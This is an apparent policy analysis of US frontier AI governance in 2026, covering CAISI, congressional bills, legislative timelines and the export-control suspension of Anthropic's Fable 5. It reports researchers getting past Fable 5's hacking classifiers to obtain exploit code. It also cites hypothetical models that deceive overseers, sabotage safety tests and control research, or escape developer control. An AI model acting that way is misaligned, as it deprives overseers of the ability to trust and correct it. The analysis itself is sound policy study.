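Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the leading role to agencies other than CAISI. It gave the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, only had to be consulted. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints the order with comments.

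The process sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting several officials, none of them from Commerce. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system.

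Days later, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gizmodo. Gizmodo also reported that some people in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd questioned Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, about the reports.

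The three agencies finished their framework around the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the tests were ready but did not immediately say what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Companies saw the framework at a closed meeting the next day. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are exempt for now, even though a developer cannot recall them after release.

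CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, so nobody outside the government and the participating companies can say how good the tests are. Readers of an unclassified evaluation such as AISI's can at least see how many attempts a model had and how often it succeeded.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with Commerce. ABC News reported in November that CAISI officials had been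 asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Security agencies or a civilian institute

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the officials who wanted this change reportedly argued that national security questions about AI belong with the national security agencies. For hacking, they have a reasonable case. The NSA routinely breaks into foreign networks and knows which skills matter in a real operation. It already has cleared staff and secure computers, while CAISI would have to build up both. Secrecy also has some value, because a detailed account of what a model can attack would help anyone planning to use it for attacks. A president would also find it harder to ignore a warning from the NSA's director than one from a small office inside a standards institute.

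CISA is a weaker choice. The White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million, according to the CNAS commentary. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, describes the agency as "in tatters" and says nearly all its senior career officials have been forced out. The order still gave CISA more work, including issuing binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian government systems.

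CNAS commentator Daniel Remler accepts that the NSA has the expertise but is puzzled that CAISI did not at least share the lead. He also thinks allies may hesitate to rely on an intelligence agency's judgment of American products. His colleague James Sanders points out that evaluators often keep their questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, even for tests of hacking ability. If the threshold is classified, the NSA could change which models it covers, and outsiders could not tell whether it had a good reason.

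The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody qualified can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE, which already have secure facilities and government contracts and do not depend on developers for money. They would assess the evidence, and the agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time to a review that can last at most 30 days, but it would let a second set of experts check the evidence while keeping the process secret.

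The order's narrow scope is a bigger problem than who runs the testing. It covers hacking but not biological weapons, misalignment or a model's ability to do AI research. It also leaves out internal models, which Sanders suggests may lead labs to keep more of their models internal. In *AI 2027*, the US AI Safety Institute attends the briefing on Agent-2 but has no visible effect on what follows. Officials in the scenario are preoccupied with hacking, and the June order has the same focus. A hacking test could alert the NSA to the skill of a model like Agent-4 without revealing that the model sabotages research on how to control it.

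Developers may feel pressure to comply even with a voluntary scheme. The CNAS commentator Caleb Withers notes that they know the government has other ways to reward or punish them, and that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk. If she is right, access is less of an obstacle than the scheme's voluntary terms suggest, and the quality of the testers matters more.

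### Expertise on automated AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor include technical expertise in government among the things states need to build, so their argument depends on governments choosing to build it, not on CAISI being good at its job today. Plan A requires more of governments, because its regulators have to judge whether AI systems far stronger than today's are safe. No government body has shown that it could do this, and Kokotajlo thinks it is what the regulators are most likely to get wrong.

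The most detailed current proposal comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and at least 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per employee, which would leave a good deal for computing power and outside contracts after salaries. They think managing a coordinated response to automated AI research would probably take substantially more. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has suggested $50–100 million.

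They care more about how CAISI works than about its size. They want it to place staff inside the frontier labs to follow major research projects, internal deployments and how each company handles risk. This would address the gap that the June order leaves, since officials on site can ask about models that have no release date. American bank supervisors do something similar at the largest banks. But resident officials may come to see problems as the labs do, or hope for jobs there, so CAISI would need to rotate them and compare their reports.

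Under the proposal, CAISI would also write guidelines for a period of very fast progress. These would cover the thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky, how much human oversight it needs, and how a company could move researchers and computing power from making models stronger to making them safer. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI development would be worthwhile. They favour preparing anyway because they think it would be cheap, and useful even if AI research is never fully automated.

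They would settle the contest between agencies by giving each a specialty. CAISI would be the government's centre for testing and advice on AI in general, the NSA would help labs protect their systems and share lessons from its own use of AI, and other agencies would handle the risks in their fields. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official while keeping its autonomy. The October reorganization may supply the direct line, but it is unclear whether CAISI will keep any autonomy. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while supporters thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

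On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI currently has no statute of its own, so an administration can easily sideline it. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted to authorize closer to $100 million, but a House rule limited them to $20 million, less than a quarter of what Fist and colleagues consider the minimum. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and receive more authority. A more ambitious draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI license private auditors and require frontier companies to hire one, though the companies could ignore the auditors' advice.

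Britain has already started hiring for this work. AISI's August job advert describes a team that tests models on AI research, hacking and autonomy, and that expects to need deeper contact with the labs over the following year. The team still depends on what the labs agree to show it. METR used extensive unpublished data to judge Anthropic's progress in automating research, and a government team with better staff but less access could not have made that judgement.

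## How fast legislatures act compared with AI development

A government generally needs a statute to get a lab's unpublished data without the company's consent, and most statutes take years to become enforceable. A statute's progress can be tracked by four dates: when it is proposed, when the legislature passes it, when its duties start to apply, and when an authority can first enforce them.

### From proposal to enforcement

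The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the EU later scrambled to add some, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. The act won final approval in May 2024 and came into force that August. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and more than two years after final approval. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office still has to apply definitions of safety that the companies partly set themselves.

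Other parts of the act have been delayed. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, largely because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the December 2027 date. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

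California needed two attempts to enact a law on frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, and it would have let the state attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The second bill probably succeeded in part because it required less of developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after SB 1047 put more weight on transparency and less on liability. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still discussing choices that California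 had to make in implementing the law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. The governor signed it six months later, and companies then got a year to prepare. The legislature took about three of the 22 months between the bill's introduction and its effective date.

Legislatures can move much faster when they are frightened. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for power to spend up to $700 billion on the assets that were causing the banks' losses. The House rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Four days later the House passed a revised version and the president signed it, 13 days after the Treasury's request. By 28 October the Treasury had invested $115 billion in eight large banks.

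| Law | Proposed | Passed | Duties or powers begin | Earliest enforcement or use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | August 2024 (vetoed); September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
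| US Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008 | 38 days |

For the AI laws, the table gives the earliest date an authority could act. A penalty would come later, after an investigation and perhaps an appeal.

The 2008 law shows that a legislature's usual pace is partly a choice, but Congress had advantages then that it would lack in an AI emergency. People with pensions could see the danger. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve already had thousands of staff who understood banks and regularly received their figures, so the statute mostly had to provide money and discretion. Congress could probably give an official the power to halt a model just as quickly, but it could not create a staff of experienced model testers in 38 days. A danger known only to a lab's own researchers would also put no pressure on legislators to act.

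### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, though its members had been drafting legislation quickly. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require outside audits and give CAISI a statutory basis, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary.

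The draft's definition of a reportable incident is in one way broader than California's or New York's, because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the definition omits a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. Officials who relied on that definition could have missed the kind of behaviour that Agent-4's overseers notice in *AI 2027*.

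Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Under the bill, private auditors called independent verification organizations would examine developers, and each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders against a developer if a catastrophic risk were imminent. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, such an order could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

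After that, progress slowed. The House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. On 13 September, Senator Adam Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and foreign interference online.

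On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Schiff introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act, the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ considerably in what officials would get to see before deciding whether to block a model.

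| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What officials would see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, largely overtaken by FRONTIER | Outside audits and incident reports | Nothing on an auditor's advice alone |
| FRONTIER Act | July version in committee; revised version proposed | Findings of independent verification organizations | Dangerous models, though the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
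| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Findings of independent verification organizations | Any covered model's release, until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests by government evaluators working inside the companies, before internal or external use | Models that fail federal standards; capability growth beyond set limits |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | CAISI's tests before release, and periodic outside assessments that include internal models | Nothing |
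| Anthropic's draft | Leaked, under revision | Findings of outside evaluators | A release, if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supplying what officials lack in *AI 2027*. Its resident evaluators could assess models before release and without relying on a company's summary. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The act's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary would get emergency halting powers almost at once. Until the other measures began, the secretary could order a halt but would lack the evaluators who might show when one was needed.

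These bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and Democrats take control. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but the committees have to start again.

### What the companies proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, accepts that governments should set the rules and that policymakers can see little of how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI wants developers to share measurements of that process with CAISI, and certified outside assessors to check both those measurements and "highly capable internal deployments". On visibility, these proposals go well beyond anything now in force in the United States.

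OpenAI's proposal would give the government little power to intervene. CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block them. Companies would have to submit to testing only once CAISI had the necessary expertise. If CAISI then missed its statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the requirement would therefore constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The deadline rule would protect companies from months of delay, but they would also benefit from it if Congress kept CAISI small.

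Politico made Anthropic's proposal public on 16 October. Under it, the government could block the release of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But officials would first have to show a court that the catastrophe was imminent, and the evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. That is plausible, since the administration had forced one of Anthropic's models offline in June, three days after its release, without any new statute. Anthropic promised to rewrite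 the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

If officials had to prove that a danger was imminent, they would find this hardest to do for misalignment. They can show a judge a jailbreak that gets hacking instructions out of a model, but in the AI 2027 scenario, the evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned does not persuade even the management of OpenBrain, the company that built it.

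### The fight over state laws

Federal lawmakers have spent much of their effort on whether to override state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described how the Senate Commerce Committee tried in 2025 to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which it tied to states' broadband funding to comply with budget rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

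The argument for a federal override of state laws is strongest for frontier AI. A model trained in one state is on sale in all of them the same day, and only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to test for some of the dangers. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common parts of the state laws, add to them, and then preempt them, a sequence it calls "reverse federalism". So far, though, only state legislatures have passed laws on frontier AI. If an override took effect at signing but the accompanying federal duties began 18 months later, officials could have less information than they do now for those 18 months. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its override made it worse than no law.

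By December the position had shifted, and none of the three main bills would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The change may lose votes. Obernolte led the version of FRONTIER that would have overridden state laws and has not formally joined the version without the override. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maloy, however, cited room for Utah's own safeguards as a reason to support the SAFE AI Act.

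### What an 18-month start-up period costs

The importance of an 18-month start-up period depends on what the labs do in the meantime. *AI 2027* uses a research progress multiplier to compare the labs' pace with that of human-only research. At a multiplier of 1.5, *AI 2027*'s figure for early 2026, the labs would make as much progress in 18 months as human-only research would in 27. At a multiplier of 10, they would make the equivalent of 15 years of human-only progress, and at 50, the equivalent of 75 years.

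The multiplier rises during the story, so no single figure fits a whole start-up period. Suppose Congress had signed an AI law at the start of April 2026, to take effect at the start of October 2027, the month the fictional memo leaks. *AI 2027* puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each figure holds until the next, OpenBrain makes about ten and a half years of algorithmic progress in those 18 months, almost 60% of it in August and September. A 16-month start-up period would have been only slightly harder on the companies and the regulator, and the law would have taken effect before most of that progress.

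These results depend on the forecast's multipliers, which are assumptions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in their story. The multipliers also exclude computing power, which grows at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster, so 18 months would bring about seven and a half years of progress at the usual pace.

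Diminishing returns matter more for a legislature. An approach good for five to ten years of human research lasts six to twelve months at a multiplier of 10 and about five to ten weeks at 50. Either way, it would run out before the 18 months were up, so the full 15 or 75 years of progress would not happen unless the AI kept finding new approaches. With an 18-month start-up period, the law would still arrive after the burst of progress at either multiplier. With a two-month start-up period, it would arrive early in the burst at a multiplier of 10 and near the end at 50.

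### Congress in *AI 2027*, and dangers inside a lab

Slow procedure only partly explains why law fails in *AI 2027*. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American rivals can no longer compete and call for immediate regulation to slow it down. They are too late because the president already backs OpenBrain, and even a faster Congress would have had to contend with him. After the leak in October, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, but they only subpoena officials, executives and members of the alignment team. By then OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a witness with two weeks to prepare would testify about a system two years of progress behind the current one. The White House gets its Oversight Committee that same month by expanding an existing contract.

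The real Congress is ahead of the fictional one in some respects, since the story mentions no bill like those now in Washington up to the point of the leak. But if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of the act would not apply until July 2028, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the story's race ending. Only the emergency power would be available in time, and the president's own commerce secretary would have to choose to use it.

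Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, so they would not expect laws to be badly mismatched to it. If they are right, legislators can watch early adopters and correct the rules, and regulators in each field can often act under existing statutes. They favour resilience partly because it does not require lawmakers to foresee each danger and legislate against it. On this view, New York's 22 months look adequate, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is a minor problem.

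The argument that slow adoption gives legislatures time to act works well for a diagnostic tool or an automated loan officer. A hospital has to buy the tool, train its staff and answer to a health regulator, and each step gives somebody a chance to object. A lab that uses a model for its own research goes through none of these steps, because it is both developer and customer and no sector regulator is responsible for AI research. It can deploy the model on the day training ends. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy therefore gives a legislature no extra time to deal with a model that sabotages its developer's safety tests.

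Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a danger inside a lab has to get out before it hurts anyone, and that it would then face patched software, monitored networks and other defences. This is a reasonable answer for a model that tries to break into other companies' systems, if somebody has paid for the defences. It also assumes that the attacker is not enormously more capable than the defenders, which Kokotajlo disputes. If the internal model's main effect is to help design its successor, outside defences have nothing to detect until the successor appears.

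Legislators have begun to treat research inside the labs as a separate problem. Besides the SAFE AI Act, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. The Office of Representative Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help building ways to pace automated AI development. Under the bill, the government would learn more about how fast the labs were moving. Such monitoring could also start sooner than a licensing system, because CAISI could collect data without first deciding what counts as safe.

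## Ordering a company to withdraw or halt a model

In June 2026, before Congress had passed any law on frontier AI, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. It acted three days after their release and about a day after Amazon warned officials of a flaw. This is the clearest example of what the US government can make a frontier lab do, but the models were already on sale, and the order did not affect most of the company's research.

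### What an order could stop

Officials might want to block a model's release, order the withdrawal of one already on sale, or stop a company from using a model internally or training one. Congress did not have AI models in mind when it wrote the statutes officials could use, and those statutes fit some of these orders much better than others.

| Order | Federal power in December 2026 | What officials would need to know |
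|---|---|---|
| Block a release | No statute; a voluntary review, backed by the threat of export controls | The planned date, what the model can do, and how well its safeguards work |
| Withdraw a released model | Export controls on foreign users, of disputed legality | How serious the flaw is, and whether other models on sale share it |
| Stop internal use | Export controls on foreign staff; no clear power over American staff | That the model exists, what it does, where its copies run, and whether it is misaligned |
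| Stop training | No power designed for the purpose | Where and when training will happen, and what the finished model is likely to do |

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, so officials considering a withdrawal can get evidence from many sources. For an internal model, they can get it only from the company, its employees and any testers the company admits. To order a halt to training, they would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, using the size of the planned run and the behaviour of earlier models.

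A president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put certain work first, and an order giving a data centre other work could in effect stop a training run. No president has used the act this way. California law offers no alternative, since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement.

### The order against Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers helped it attack those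 safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to report that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, but also develops competing models. The White House reportedly asked the NSA to check the finding, and the NSA concluded that users could bypass the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

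Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take them down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff.

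Lutnick's letter did not forbid sales to US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. A company that could verify nationality might have gone on serving Americans, and a lab that expected a similar order could build those checks.

### The dispute over the flaw

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether this required an unusually capable model. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

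Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that software defenders need to ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals eventually signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

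The administration described the bypass as much more serious. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Officials also had a reason for concern that Anthropic's comparison does not fully address. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that the company had itself judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If users could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, they would have much the same model.

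Amazon's results alone did not show that users could remove the safeguards in general. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which gets one kind of forbidden help, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the help Amazon obtained was ordinary, though a variation on the same technique might conceivably have obtained more.

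Anthropic has the better technical case on the published evidence, but the company produced most of that evidence, and the government has not published its own. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A short suspension while experts looked for a wider bypass would have been easier to defend than controls that lasted 18 days.

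### The export-control theory

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

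The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict a much wider group, including civilians from countries such as Britain and Canada.

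Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule clearly could cover giving a foreign engineer a model's weights. A Fable 5 customer receives only the model's answers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that providing them releases the technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

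Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can train its own model on millions of answers from Fable 5, a process called distillation, and so extract the technology indirectly. Ordinary software poses the same problem, because a skilled programmer can partly reverse-engineer the original code from the version that runs on a computer. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Harvard Law Review questions whether distillation should count if reverse engineering does not.

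Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify restricting those answers more readily than banning every foreigner from asking the model anything. He also notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not cover it.

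On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's requirements for interagency review and public notice, what tests it had relied on, and what would persuade it to restore access. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told another House committee in July that Commerce's letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) also reported that he denied the decision was "based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own technical analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

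Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably removed the best chance for a court to decide whether they were lawful. Anthropic had reasons to negotiate, including a planned stock-market listing that a long dispute with Washington could have damaged.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to let its own foreign staff use the model. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the letter granted no exemption for Fable 5, so foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but apparently not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the approved list "at any time".

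Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users soon complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

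Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning its own technical staff to help with testing. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. These commitments go further than its existing testing agreement, but they do not provide for officials to stop internal use or training.

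OpenAI was affected almost immediately, when the government asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW. General release followed in July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this limited preview as government-mandated. Axios reported that OpenAI complained such reviews were not sustainable. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

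The order of 2 June had created a voluntary review and expressly ruled out licensing. Ten days later, companies had seen what might happen if they ignored the government's wishes. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process. In practice, officials gained some power to delay releases without a new statute. They would lose much of it if a company refused to comply and a court decided that using a model is not an export.

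### What the episode says about capacity

The executive branch overrode the objections of a company worth almost a trillion dollars within a day of a warning and without new legislation, and it obtained changes to the product before allowing it back. This is strong evidence against any forecast that assumes the US government is unwilling to confront a leading lab. The Center for AI Safety suggests that a government willing to restrict a model over hacking might also forbid the full automation of AI research.

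The process looks much worse. Officials had access to Fable 5's safeguards before release but acted after it, on information from a competitor. They published no standard by which Anthropic could have known the flaw was unacceptable, and they left models on sale that could produce the same results. Anthropic had also made enemies in the administration by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls, which made it easier to suspect that they were a punishment.

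Each reading is partly right, because the government could decide and enforce but gave little sign that it had understood the flaw first. A more careful review might have led to a narrower order, such as one to block a single technique while the model stayed online. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by moving to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and technically grounded process.

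The alleged danger was also misuse rather than misalignment, so an outsider with an account could test for it. To stop a model because it may be deceiving its developers, officials would need evidence from inside the lab and agreement on how much is enough.

### Internal use and training

The June letter restricted internal use by Anthropic's foreign employees but not by its American ones. For two weeks, the foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence, and the restriction on Fable 5 apparently lasted until 30 June. A spokesperson declined to say whether particular foreign-born staff would lose access, according to a Reuters report carried by LBC. Anthropic's statements describe suspending customers' access and do not mention a halt to internal work.

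The June letter did not stop training either. Its published terms named two finished models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and during the suspension Anthropic trained the new classifier that helped persuade officials to lift the controls. By 15 July the company also had Model 2, the stronger internal model covered by its risk report. The letter's published terms would not have applied to Model 2 because they did not name it.

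Export law has a stronger legal basis for restricting access to a model inside a lab than outside it. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example of a controllable technology, and such a control would apply to foreign researchers who work directly with them. He warns that it could exclude some of the people needed to repair a dangerous model. It would also be a poor way to halt research, because the company could reassign the work to Americans and the rule would not apply to the AI itself, which has no nationality.

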